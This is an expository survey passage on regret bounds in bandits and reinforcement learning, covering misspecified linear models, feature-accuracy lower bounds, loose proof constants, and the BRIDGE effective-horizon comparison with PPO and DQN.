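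The older theorems also assume diffuse priors, which spread their probability widely enough for the learner to try every arm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, make this point about their own bound, whose penalty does not shrink with T either. A diffuse prior is the closest equivalent to a generous σ, and it also leads to extra plays, whereas an informative prior lets the learner mostly skip arms that look hopeless. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term in Cai and colleagues' bound is 0.59 per round. If a correct prior leaves only 20 arms with more than a 1/T chance of being best, a refined version of the bound gives 0.18. But the learner also ignores a good arm if the prior wrongly rules it out.

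In both of these papers, a sequence model trained on past problems can replace an explicit prior, and the penalty depends on how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the true distribution would. Zhang and colleagues treat problems in which the best action varies with the context, such as who is reading a news site. Their penalty per round is √(2 × excess prediction loss), where the loss is the total over all actions and rounds. Their experiments have 10 actions and 500 rounds, so a penalty of at most 0.1 would require an excess loss of at most 0.005 over 5,000 outcomes, or one millionth per outcome. They found that models with lower prediction loss had lower regret, so the loss can help rank models even when the bound is too loose to predict the size of the regret.

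## Working out what a wrong model of rewards or values costs

Linear bandit algorithms such as OFUL learn quickly because they predict the rewards of most arms instead of trying them. OFUL's regret after T rounds is at most on the order of d√T for d features, up to logarithmic factors and regardless of the number of arms, provided the linear model is right. If the model is wrong, a bad prediction can make the algorithm stop trying the best arm, so it never collects the data that would correct the prediction. A few unlucky rewards or a bad prior can also cause this, but a wrong model can cause it without bad luck and despite plenty of accurate data on the other arms.

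### One wrong arm among many

In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) studied algorithms whose expected regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, on every linear problem with bounded rewards. They proved that for any such algorithm there is a problem in which all arms but one fit the linear model and the algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to T.

The proof works by counting plays. Suppose an algorithm guarantees an expected regret of at most 10,000 over a million rounds on every linear problem with ten features (d√T, ignoring constants). Suppose it faces one arm with an average reward of 0.5 and 200,000 arms with an average of 0. Each play of an inferior arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so the expected number of such plays is at most 20,000, or 0.1 per inferior arm. At least one of these arms therefore has at least a 90% chance of never being played.

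If that arm's average were 1 and nothing else changed, the learner would receive the same rewards as before until it tried the arm. It would therefore behave the same way and still have a 90% chance of never trying it. In the runs where it never tried the arm, it would lose at least 0.5 in every round, so its expected regret would be at least 450,000.

Ghosh and colleagues' version needs only about √T arms. The neglected arm then gets a few plays instead of none, and they show that with some fixed probability the learner continues to neglect it. With that many arms, UCB, which ignores the features and tries every arm, would have regret of order T^(3/4). This grows faster than d√T, but the loss per round still goes to zero.

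The theorem concerns a large error. The deviating arm is wrong by 1, and nothing about the other arms hints at it.

Ghosh and colleagues show in a second theorem that OFUL can also fail with two arms and one feature. Suppose the arms have feature values 1 and 2, so the model predicts average rewards of θ and 2θ, but the true averages are −0.5 and −0.2. Fitting arm 1's data alone gives θ = −0.5, and fitting arm 2's alone gives θ = −0.1. Any mixture of the two gives a negative θ, which makes arm 1 look better. OFUL starts on arm 2 because of its optimism. Once its confidence interval excludes positive values of θ, it switches permanently to arm 1 and loses 0.3 per round.

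Ghosh and colleagues measured how far real rewards are from linear, using 20,000 rows of search-ranking data from Yahoo. They grouped the rows into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an arm with 50 features. The reward was the users' rating, which runs from 0 to 4 and averaged 1.13. A linear fit missed the arms' average ratings by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst, and OFUL had higher regret than UCB.

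The proposed remedy is a test before the main run. The learner plays each of d + 1 arms k times, fits the weights to the results from d of them, and checks whether the prediction for the last arm agrees with its measured average. If it does, the learner continues with OFUL, and otherwise with UCB. On the Yahoo data, the learner correctly chose UCB with k = 70, which took 3,570 rounds of sampling, but wrongly chose OFUL with k = 10. The test is also unlikely to detect a single deviating arm, because that arm would have to be among those sampled.

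### A loss that lasts as long as the run

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study errors that are small for every arm. For k arms and a misspecification level of ε, their algorithm has expected regret of at most a constant times

√(dT log(Tk)) + εT√d log T.

When there are too many arms for log k to be useful, the learning term becomes d√(T log T) and the error term stays as it is. Without the logarithms, this second form is

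d√T + ε√d·T.

With 100 features, an ε of 0.01 and rewards that span a range of 1, the error term allows a loss of order 0.1 per round, ten times ε. The learning term is 100/√T per round, which is 1 after 10,000 rounds, 0.1 after a million and 0.01 after 100 million. The two terms are equal at T = d/ε², or a million rounds, and beyond that point a longer run hardly improves the guarantee. With a moderate number of arms, the learning term is only √(d/T) per round, so the two terms are equal much earlier, at about 1/ε² = 10,000 rounds.

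For the Yahoo data, an ε of 0.67 and 50 features would give ε√d = 4.7, more than the full range of the ratings. One badly fitted arm is enough to make the bound useless, even though the typical error is 0.15. Choosing weights to minimise the worst error would reduce ε somewhat.

The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Suppose 100 arms each have a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and one more arm has all 100 features equal to 0.1. The single-feature arms have an average reward of 0.01, and the mixed arm has an average reward of 0. Setting all weights to zero fits every arm to within 0.01. But a learner that has tried only the single-feature arms will estimate every weight at 0.01 and predict 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the mixed arm. This error is √100 = 10 times as large as 0.01 because the small errors in the weights all have the same sign and add up.

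With a poor choice of arms to measure, the errors could add up to much more than ε√d. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the measured rewards, so measurement errors of up to ε can shift it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Lattimore and colleagues use a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that measurements can always be spread over the arms so that this sum is at most √d for every prediction. A variant that needs fewer distinct arms gives √(2d). With 100 features, 627 well-chosen arms are enough, however many arms there are. If the rewards carry no noise, the arm with the highest prediction then has a reward within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best arm's, or about 0.30 when ε = 0.01.

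Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The average squared error after n observations is then of order d/n + ε², with no d multiplying the ε². A bandit learner chooses its own cases by picking the arms with the highest predictions, which are often the ones where errors have added up.

### How accurate the features have to be

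No algorithm can avoid the growth with √d altogether. The example that proves this comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), and Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to bandits. One arm out of k, the needle, has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. Without features, a learner has to try (k + 1)/2 arms on average to find the needle.

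We can give each arm a feature vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. With d ≥ 8 ln k/ε² dimensions, there are k such vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most ε in absolute value. If the model uses the needle's vector as its weights, it predicts 1 for the needle and between −ε and ε for every other arm, so the features are accurate to within ε. But the vectors are the same whichever arm is the needle, so they don't help the learner find it.

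With a fixed number of features, the same construction works for a needle of height ε√(d/(8 ln k)), which is 0.0095 for a million arms, 100 features and ε = 0.01. A much simpler argument gives a larger loss in this case. Errors of up to 0.01 can hide one arm with a reward of 0.01 among arms with −0.01, and a learner that misses it loses 0.02 per round. The worst case is therefore at least 0.02 per round, while the upper bound is of order 0.1. With 10,000 features, the needle is 0.095 high and the upper bound's ε√d is 1. The needle height and ε√d differ by a factor of √(8 ln k), about 10.5 for a million arms, before counting the constants and logarithms in the upper bound. The √d therefore describes how the worst-case loss grows with the number of features but is a poor estimate of its size.

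The paper by Du and colleagues seemed to conflict with older results in which accurate linear features were enough for fast learning. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, found that the results apply to different values of ε√d. The needle construction needs ε√d to be at least √(8 ln k). Van Roy and Dong's upper bound guarantees that a learner can quickly find an arm within ¼ of the best if ε√d is at most 1/100. Neither result covers most of the range in between.

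Van Roy and Dong attribute the difference to how much information the features contain. With k arms and d features, random vectors achieve an error of √(8 ln k/d) on a needle without containing any information about it, so features with an error that large may be worthless. The formula can therefore serve as a rough check on a particular set of features. For a million arms and 100 features, it gives 1.05, which is no better than predicting zero everywhere, so an error of 0.01 would have to reflect real information in the features. With 10,000 features it gives about 0.1, so a fit to within 0.1 is little evidence that the features are informative.

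### Errors that pass from step to step

An MDP can easily hide a reward among many action sequences. With two actions per step and 20 steps per episode, there are about a million sequences, and perhaps only one leads to a reward. The number of sequences, k, doubles with each step, so ln k grows in proportion to the episode length H. Du and colleagues prove that a learner may need a number of episodes exponential in H if the features approximate the values of all policies only to within an error of order √(H/d). This holds even if the learner knows all the transitions and nothing is random.

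Du and colleagues prove the same result for features that approximate the rewards and transitions instead of the values. Even when a linear function of the features picks the optimal action in every state by a clear margin, the learner may need exponentially many episodes to find it. A model class that contains the optimal policy therefore doesn't guarantee efficient learning. They attribute the difficulty to the choice of data. Fitting the model would be easy for a fixed distribution of states, but the learner lacks information about which states matter.

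Smaller errors are manageable if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action. Lattimore and colleagues analyse an algorithm that improves its policy in rounds. In each round, it estimates the current policy's values at a few well-chosen state-action pairs, extends the estimates to all the others by least squares, and switches to the policy that is best according to these estimates. If the features approximate the values of every policy to within ε, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that build up over the rounds, and the other from acting on slightly wrong values.

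With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values run from 0 to 10. An ε of 0.01 is a thousandth of this range, but with 100 features the bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is the whole range. Reducing the bound to 1 requires an ε of 0.001.

Algorithms based on value iteration need a different kind of accuracy. Value iteration works backwards from the last step. For each state and action it forms a target, which is the reward plus the best predicted value at the next state, and then fits a linear function to the targets. The predictions are linear, but the targets they produce may not be close to linear. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) measures this mismatch. Each linear function in the class, used as the prediction for the next step, produces a set of targets, and some linear function fits those targets most closely. The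 inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest error left by these best fits, over all states, actions, steps and next-step functions.

I is zero in every linear MDP, but it can also be zero in MDPs that are not linear, so assuming a low I is weaker than assuming a linear MDP. Zanette and colleagues also construct an MDP where I is zero but the values of some policy are not linear, and another where the values of all policies are linear but I is above zero. Saying that features are "accurate to within 0.01" therefore means little for an MDP unless we know which functions they approximate. Adding features cannot raise ε in a bandit, but it can raise I in an MDP, because each new function in the class is also a possible prediction for the next step, which creates new targets that the class has to fit.

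Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, has regret over K episodes of order

Hd√K + H√d·I·K,

up to logarithms, with d features at every step and values of at most 1. They prove a lower bound of the same order. With 10 steps, 100 features and I = 0.01, the error term is 1 per episode, so the bound allows the learner to lose everything. With I = 0.001 it is 0.1 per episode, and the learning term falls to that level after 100 million episodes.

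ELEANOR is hard to use in practice. It takes I as an input, and in every episode it has to solve an optimisation problem over all steps at once. Zanette and colleagues give no efficient method for doing this. The difficulty comes from exploration. LSVI-UCB encourages exploration by adding a bonus to each predicted value, and the sum is no longer linear. In a linear MDP this is harmless, because any prediction for the next step gives linear targets. When the only assumption is that I is small, the targets can be far from linear, and the errors can grow exponentially from step to step. ELEANOR avoids this by adjusting the weights instead of the values.

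### When a wrong model does little harm

The bounds so far use the largest error anywhere and assume that it occurs where it does the most damage. In an MDP, the largest error may be in a state that no policy reaches more than once in 10,000 episodes. A prediction error of 1 there adds at most 0.0001 per episode to any policy's average error.

Older analyses of approximate dynamic programming use average errors for this reason. According to Du and colleagues, these analyses require a bound on how much more often a policy visits a state than that state appears in the data, a ratio called the concentrability coefficient, and assuming such a bound is itself restrictive. Li and Yang proposed a local condition in 2024. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limiting the error only over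 the states and actions that the relevant policies visit.

The relevant policies have to include good ones that the learner hasn't tried. In the example with 200,000 inferior arms, the model was wrong only about the good arm, which the learner never played in nine runs out of ten. The model would therefore fit the logged data from those runs perfectly.

The cost of misspecification also depends on the gaps between the arms' expected rewards. If the best arm beats every other arm by more than 2ε, then a linear function that is accurate to within ε ranks it first. The learner still has to find such a function, and extrapolation can again multiply the error by about √d. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, show that if ε is below about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap, a learner can keep its regret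 below a constant of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long the run. They also prove that efficient learning is impossible in the worst case when ε is much above that level.

Their algorithm achieves this by choosing arms as OFUL does but adding a round to the regression only if the chosen arm's uncertainty was above a threshold. The model's errors widen the confidence region by ε√n, where n is the number of rounds in the regression. In plain OFUL n grows without limit, but here it stays bounded because each added round reduces the uncertainty until no arm exceeds the threshold. In the rounds left out, the uncertainty is so low that the chosen arm must be less than Δ worse than the best. Every suboptimal arm is at least Δ worse, so the chosen arm is optimal.

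The theorem's constants are very large. With d = 100 features, a gap Δ of 0.1, a noise level of 1, vectors and weights of length at most 1 and a 1% risk of failure, Δ/√d is 0.01, but the theorem requires an ε of at most about 0.000012. The constant that limits the regret is then nearly 10¹², so the theorem gives no information about runs shorter than that. Zhang and colleagues report good results on synthetic and real data, which suggests that the algorithm works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires. When the arms change from round to round, Δ is the smallest gap in any round, so a single near-tie can make it tiny.

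A model may also be accurate near the optimum and poor elsewhere. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow an arm's error to be as large as ρ times the amount by which the arm falls short of the best. With ρ = 0.2, the model may be wrong by 0.1 about an arm that is 0.5 below the best, but it has to be exactly right about the best arm. (A weaker version of the condition lets all predictions be off by the same constant.) If r is the regret of one round, the model's error in that round is at most ρr. The regret is then at most the shortfall that the linear model itself predicts, plus ρr, and rearranging gives

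r ≤ (predicted shortfall)/(1 − ρ).

The error therefore inflates the regret by a factor and adds no permanent loss.

Liu and colleagues prove that unmodified OFUL, which they call LinUCB, keeps its √T regret under this condition if ρ is small enough. The limit on ρ shrinks only like 1/√(log T) as the number of rounds T grows, and this factor is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but the limit also contains a factor of 1/(8d), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, a million rounds and the other constants set to 1, ρ has to be below 0.0004. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) raises the limit to the order of 1/√d, whatever the length of the run, with an algorithm that eliminates arms in phases.

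Even an error larger than the gap can be harmless. Suppose the two arms with feature values 1 and 2 instead have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.7. Data from arm 1 alone give θ = 0.6, and data from arm 2 alone give θ = 0.35. Any mixture of the two gives a positive θ, so OFUL settles on arm 2, the better arm, even though the best linear fit is wrong by 0.17 and the gap is only 0.1. In the earlier version, with average rewards of −0.5 and −0.2, the error was smaller relative to the gap (0.27 against 0.3), but OFUL chose the wrong arm forever. The outcome here depends on whether the weights that the learner fits to its own data rank the best arm first, and ε alone doesn't determine that.

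### A squared error under a different measure of regret

Hong and colleagues obtain an error term that looks much smaller. They study learners that maximise the reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence between the learner's policy and a reference policy. Developers use this objective when they fine-tune language models on human feedback. A large η lets the policy move far from the reference. The best policy under this objective, the Gibbs policy, multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

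For bandits, their bound on the regret is of order

η × (complexity of the model class × logarithms + Tζ²),

where ζ is their symbol for ε. For MDPs the error term is ηH³Tζ². With η = 1 and ζ = 0.01, the bandit error term is 0.0001 per round, compared with 0.1 in the linear example. The square appears because the Gibbs policy changes smoothly with the predicted rewards, and a small departure from the maximum of a smooth objective costs an amount proportional to its square. A learner that always plays the arm with the highest prediction has no such protection, since a tiny error can move it from one arm to another.

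The regret in this theorem is the shortfall in the regularised objective, so it can be zero while the learner loses expected reward in every round. If two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy picks them equally often and η is 1, the Gibbs policy chooses the better action only 73% of the time. It therefore earns an average of 0.27 less per round than always choosing that action would, although its regret under the theorem is zero.

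The form of the error term is also open to doubt because it has no factor that grows with d. In the earlier example of a needle among k arms, take a uniform reference policy and η = 2 ln k. The Gibbs policy for the true rewards scores about ½, and a learner that hasn't found the needle scores about zero at best. In a run of k/4 rounds, the learner has at least a 75% chance of never finding the needle, so it loses more than a third of a point per round on average. Random features with (ln k)³ dimensions achieve ζ² = 8/(ln k)², which makes the error term 16/ln k per round. This goes to zero as k grows. The complexity term per round does too, because its total grows only as a power of ln k while the length of the run grows in proportion to k. The bound therefore falls below the loss that every learner must incur. Multiplying Tζ² by d would remove the conflict.

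### Learning without knowing the size of the error

When the arms change from round to round, OFUL can suffer a loss far out of proportion to ε. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and true weights of ½ and −½. In the first half of the run, the learner is given only one arm per round, alternating between features (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The rewards should be ε/2 and −ε/2, but errors of size ε turn them into −ε/2 and ε/2, so the learner estimates the weights as −½ and ½. In the second half, it can choose between (2, 1), worth about ½, and (0, 0), worth 0. It predicts a reward of −½ for (2, 1), so it picks (0, 0). That arm provides no information about the weights, so the learner keeps its wrong estimate and loses about ½ per round.

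With ε = 0.01, the learner must run for around 70 million rounds before it is confident enough to make this mistake. Zanette and colleagues call such errors adversarial and expect OFUL to do well on less contrived problems.

Both papers propose widening the confidence region to allow for the model's errors. In Zanette and colleagues' version, the extra width after t rounds is ε√t. OFUL's existing width for noise is of order √d, so the correction becomes important after about d/ε² rounds, which is again a million rounds in the example with 100 features. The corrected algorithm has regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, but the user has to supply ε. As with the noise level, overestimating ε only loosens the bound, but underestimating it can leave the truth outside the region.

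If the set of arms is fixed, the learner doesn't need to know ε. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm, phased elimination, plays a well-spread set of the remaining arms and fits the weights by least squares. It then drops every arm whose prediction is below the highest by more than noise could explain, and repeats the process with twice as many plays. The test for dropping an arm ignores the model's errors, so it can eliminate the best arm, but an arm at most 2ε(1 + 2√d) worse will survive. The best remaining arm can be lost this way in every phase, and there are about log T phases, so the error term includes a factor of log T. A user who knows ε can remove that factor by making the test more lenient. In the example with 100 features, the possible loss in a single phase is 0.42, so after three such losses the bound exceeds the whole range of the rewards.

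Phased elimination can't handle arms that change with the context, and Lattimore and colleagues left that case open. Zhang and colleagues report that Takemura and co-authors settled it in 2021 with an existing algorithm, SupLinUCB, whose regret is similar to that of the corrected OFUL. SupLinUCB keeps a separate data set and regression at each of several levels. In each round it starts at level 1 with all the available arms. If some arm's uncertainty at level l is above 2^(−l), it plays that arm and stores the result at that level. Otherwise it drops the arms whose predictions are clearly below the best one and moves to the next level. Each level stores only rounds with high uncertainty, so its data set stays small and the model's errors accumulate little. Zhang and colleagues prove that SupLinUCB also achieves their constant regret when ε is small compared with the gap, and that it doesn't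 need the gap as an input either.

Another approach is to run the learner with several guesses for ε, which Hong and colleagues suggest for their own algorithms, following Li and Yang. The guesses form a grid such as 1, ½, ¼, and eleven guesses reach down to about 0.001. The smallest guess above the true ε is less than twice as large, so the learner that uses it has an error term at most twice what it would be with the true value, or four times if the term contains ζ². The remaining loss comes from having to find out during the run which guess to trust, which a selector does. There is no guarantee for guesses below the true ε, and a learner that uses one may look good for a long time before it fails, as OFUL does in Lattimore and colleagues' example.

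## Checking whether a bound predicts performance

Even when every setting is correct, a bound can be far above the regret of an actual run. In the two-armed example with 1,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, UCB's proof limits arm B to about 442 plays, which gives the regret ceiling of 222. A rough calculation puts the regret of a typical run at around 30. UCB always plays the arm with the higher index, so the two indices are about equal towards the end. If the sample means are close to the true means, B's confidence width must then exceed A's by the gap of 0.5. That happens when A has had about 940 plays and B about 60, each of which loses 0.5 on average.

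Two valid steps in the proof make the constant loose and account for this factor of seven. The first allows B's sample mean to overshoot by a full width, which raises the bound on B's plays from about 110 to 442. The second ignores A's width, which still adds 0.17 to A's index at the end of the run and keeps B's plays down to about 60 instead of 110.

A bound also gets looser when it has to cover more problems. A worst-case bound holds for every problem in a broad class, while an instance-dependent bound uses properties of the particular problem, such as its gaps. The difference is one of degree, because an instance-dependent bound still covers the worst problem with those properties. The bound of 222 is instance-dependent, since it uses the gap of 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the version that uses the gap gives 296, while Kandasamy's other bound, which holds whatever the gaps are, gives about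 4,200.

Sometimes the theorem is about a different algorithm from the one being run. Practitioners of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies or values, mostly run algorithms such as PPO and DQN. PPO adjusts a policy in small steps, and DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning. Both explore by acting partly at random. Much of the theory concerns algorithms that explore systematically, as UCB does, and bounds for those algorithms don't apply to PPO or DQN.

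### What the constants do to a comparison

Many papers report only the order of a bound, so a reader can't work out its value. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, give every constant. UCBVI extends UCB to MDPs by adding an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state. With a simple bonus of the Hoeffding type, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

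10eHL√(SAT) + (8/3)eH²S²AL²,

where e is 2.718, T is the total number of steps and L = ln(5HSAT/δ). One of their experiments has 3 states, 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 83 million. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the regret cannot exceed 10 million in any case. The bound only falls below the largest possible regret after about 68 million episodes.

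A more refined bonus, of the Bernstein type, takes into account how much the value of the next state varies. For long runs its bound has the better order, but it includes a term of 616eH²S²AL², which brings the total to about 3.3 billion in this example. Going by the bounds, the Hoeffding version looks 40 times better, and it would stay ahead for roughly 90 billion episodes. In the experiments, the Bernstein version had far lower regret. (Drago and colleagues ran the Hoeffding version with its original, wider bonus, but the bound for that is about 1.1 billion, so the bounds still rank the two versions the wrong way round.)

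The constants in a proof also affect what the algorithm does, because the algorithm's bonus comes from the proof. Drago and colleagues tightened the analysis, which reduced the main part of the Bernstein bonus by a factor of √2. The leading term of the bound fell by a factor of only 5/4, but the measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87.

They also tested MVP, which has a better guarantee. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it reaches the best possible order of regret without the long initial period that Chi and colleagues report for UCBVI. But MVP's constants are much larger. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which the learner has to keep swimming against a current, UCBVI's regret had begun to flatten while MVP's was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

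Instance-dependent bounds can have the same weakness. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study LSVI-UCB++, an improved version of LSVI-UCB for linear MDPs. Its worst-case regret over K episodes is of order d√(H³K), for d features and H steps. Their new bound uses the smallest gap Δ between action values, and is of order

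d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the first term is a million and the second is 100 billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound of 316√K stays lower until K reaches about 10¹⁷. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the first term only, so the second may be a product of the proof. In their experiments the regret grew roughly logarithmically, as the new bound suggests, even though the bound was no guide to its size.

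A loose bound can still show which changes should help. *SafeExplorer* (2026) includes a theorem whose constant is about 200,000 when rewards are at most 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. The paper describes the constant as loose and relies only on the claim that the bound tightens as one quantity falls. Experiments in three environments support that claim.

### Testing bounds against deep reinforcement learning

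*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) contains the most thorough comparison of bounds with performance as of 2023. Calculating an instance-dependent bound requires information such as the number of states, which was unknown for most popular test problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that lists every state, reward and transition. The resulting collection, BRIDGE, has 155 MDPs, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds. All are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. Many are shortened versions, with 10 to 200 steps per episode, and the largest have tens of millions of states.

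They ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each problem and recorded how many steps each took to find an optimal policy. PPO succeeded on 95 problems and DQN on 117. They then compared these numbers with five bounds on sample complexity. The rank correlation shows whether problems with higher bounds take longer to solve. The median ratio is the typical factor by which the bound and the measured number differ, in either direction. The accuracy is the share of problems for which the bound correctly predicts success or failure, using the best cut-off. The results for PPO were:

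| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation | Median ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | TA^T/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | TL | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Effective planning window | T²A^W | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| UCB-type | SAT | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | T²A^H | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

In these formulas, T is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. L is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. W is how many steps ahead a learner must count rewards to choose correctly, and H is the effective horizon.

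The UCB-type bound is the closest in size to the measured step counts, but it ranks the problems almost as badly as the worst-case bound does. This can happen because the measured counts fall within a limited range. If they all lie between 1,000 and 5 million steps, for example, a constant guess of 70,000 is never wrong by more than a factor of about 71, but it can't be used to tell which problem is harder. The UCB-type bound comes from an algorithm that systematically explores every state. PPO's performance depends more on how easily random play finds rewards, which can differ greatly between two games with the same number of states.

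PPO solved 61% of the problems, so a baseline that always predicts success would be right 61% of the time. The worst-case bound's accuracy of 63% is hardly better. For DQN, the baseline is 75% and the effective horizon again reaches 86%, with a correlation of 0.74 and a median ratio of 67.

The correlations and ratios cover only the problems that the algorithm solved. On those problems, DQN's measured number of steps had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, and the median ratio between the two was 2.3. A trial run with a different algorithm was therefore about as good as the best bound at ranking problems and much better at predicting the number of steps.

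### How the effective horizon works

The effective horizon comes from an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy, which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. To choose the first action, it plays every possible sequence of k actions m times, each time continuing with random actions until the episode ends, and averages the total reward for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then chooses the second action in the same way.

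GORP chooses T actions and tries A^k sequences for each. It plays each sequence in m episodes of T steps, so the total is T²A^k·m steps. This equals T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With 3 actions available at each step, 50 steps per episode, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 5 and GORP takes 607,500 steps.

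If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the earlier example with a million sequences, H is close to T. Worst-case theory describes such problems well. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes one called Deep Sea, a grid with N rows in which the learner gets the main reward only by moving right at every step. Random play succeeds with probability 2^(−N), or about one in a billion for 30 rows. Of the three algorithms tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, worked on large grids.

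If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H is small. It stays small even if the learner receives all of these rewards at the end of the episode, because GORP's random play continues to the end. But this delay would make the effective planning window W the whole episode, so the bound based on W would be as bad as the worst case.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each solved the problem in fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2, so T²A^H is about 180 million steps, still over a hundred times what either algorithm needed.

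One step of search is enough on 104 of the 155 problems, because the best action is always the one with the highest average reward when all later actions are random. This was true of 80 of the 95 problems that PPO solved and 24 of the 60 that it didn't. Predicting that PPO will solve a problem exactly when this property holds would be right 75% of the time.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the property always holds in deterministic problems where no two sequences of actions lead to the same state and only a correct final result is rewarded. A language model writing a solution to a mathematics problem fits this description. In such problems, an action's average reward under random play is proportional to the chance of ending with a correct result, so an action that makes success impossible scores zero and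 any other action scores above zero. But the theorem does not establish how many samples are needed to detect this difference. A problem with a single rewarded sequence meets all the theorem's conditions and still has an effective horizon close to T.

GORP's sample complexity is T²A^H by the definition of H, so the high correlation in BRIDGE mainly shows that PPO and DQN need many samples where GORP does. T²A^H is not a proven upper bound for PPO or DQN, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove similar bounds for two variants of GORP that more closely resemble these algorithms.

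### Randomness and generalisation

Calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the problem, and anyone with that table could compute the optimal policy directly. The measure can help explain results on test problems, but it can't predict performance on an unknown one. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that it applies only to deterministic problems with a finite set of actions and ignores generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar states.

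A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), addresses randomness and part of the generalisation problem. It modifies the BRIDGE problems so that each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP solved only 26 of the 155 modified problems, because it learns a fixed list of actions, which no longer works when the outcome varies. The paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, also collects data through random play, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward from each state and action. It solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO.

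SQIRL's number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was only 0.48. SQIRL never succeeded where both others failed. This suggests that the same properties make a problem easy for all three. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL's k and m separately for each problem, and a user with an unknown problem would need extra runs to do the same.

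These experiments compare algorithms with each other and do not test SQIRL's bound. The bound is of order kT³A^H̄, multiplied by factors for the network's complexity and the desired accuracy. Here H̄ = k + log_A(1/Δ²), and Δ is the smallest gap between action values when an episode's total reward is at most 1. With T = 50 steps, A = 3 actions, k = 1 and Δ = 0.01, kT³A^H̄ alone is 3.75 billion, while the experiments ran for only 5 million steps.

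### Other measures of difficulty

Before BRIDGE, *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) made a similar comparison for tabular algorithms, which keep a separate estimate for every state and action. It used small artificial problems and quantities that appear in regret bounds. One was the diameter, the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this number is largest. In one family of grid worlds, raising the chance that the environment would replace the learner's action with a random one made the diameter rise faster than the regret of a well-tuned algorithm. The added randomness made it harder to reach a particular state deliberately, which increased the diameter, but it also made values easier to estimate, which the diameter doesn't measure. Making the grids larger instead caused regret to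 rise faster than the diameter.

In Conserva and Rauber's larger benchmark, the regret of UCRL2, an algorithm with a proved guarantee, tended to be higher on problems with a larger diameter. PSRL also has a guarantee, but on one group of 20 problems its normalised regret averaged 0.59, compared with 0.17 for UCRL2. Conserva and Rauber attribute this to slow computation, which a regret bound leaves out because it is stated in terms of the number of interactions. PSRL often reached the ten-minute limit for learning before completing a quarter of the 500,000 steps.

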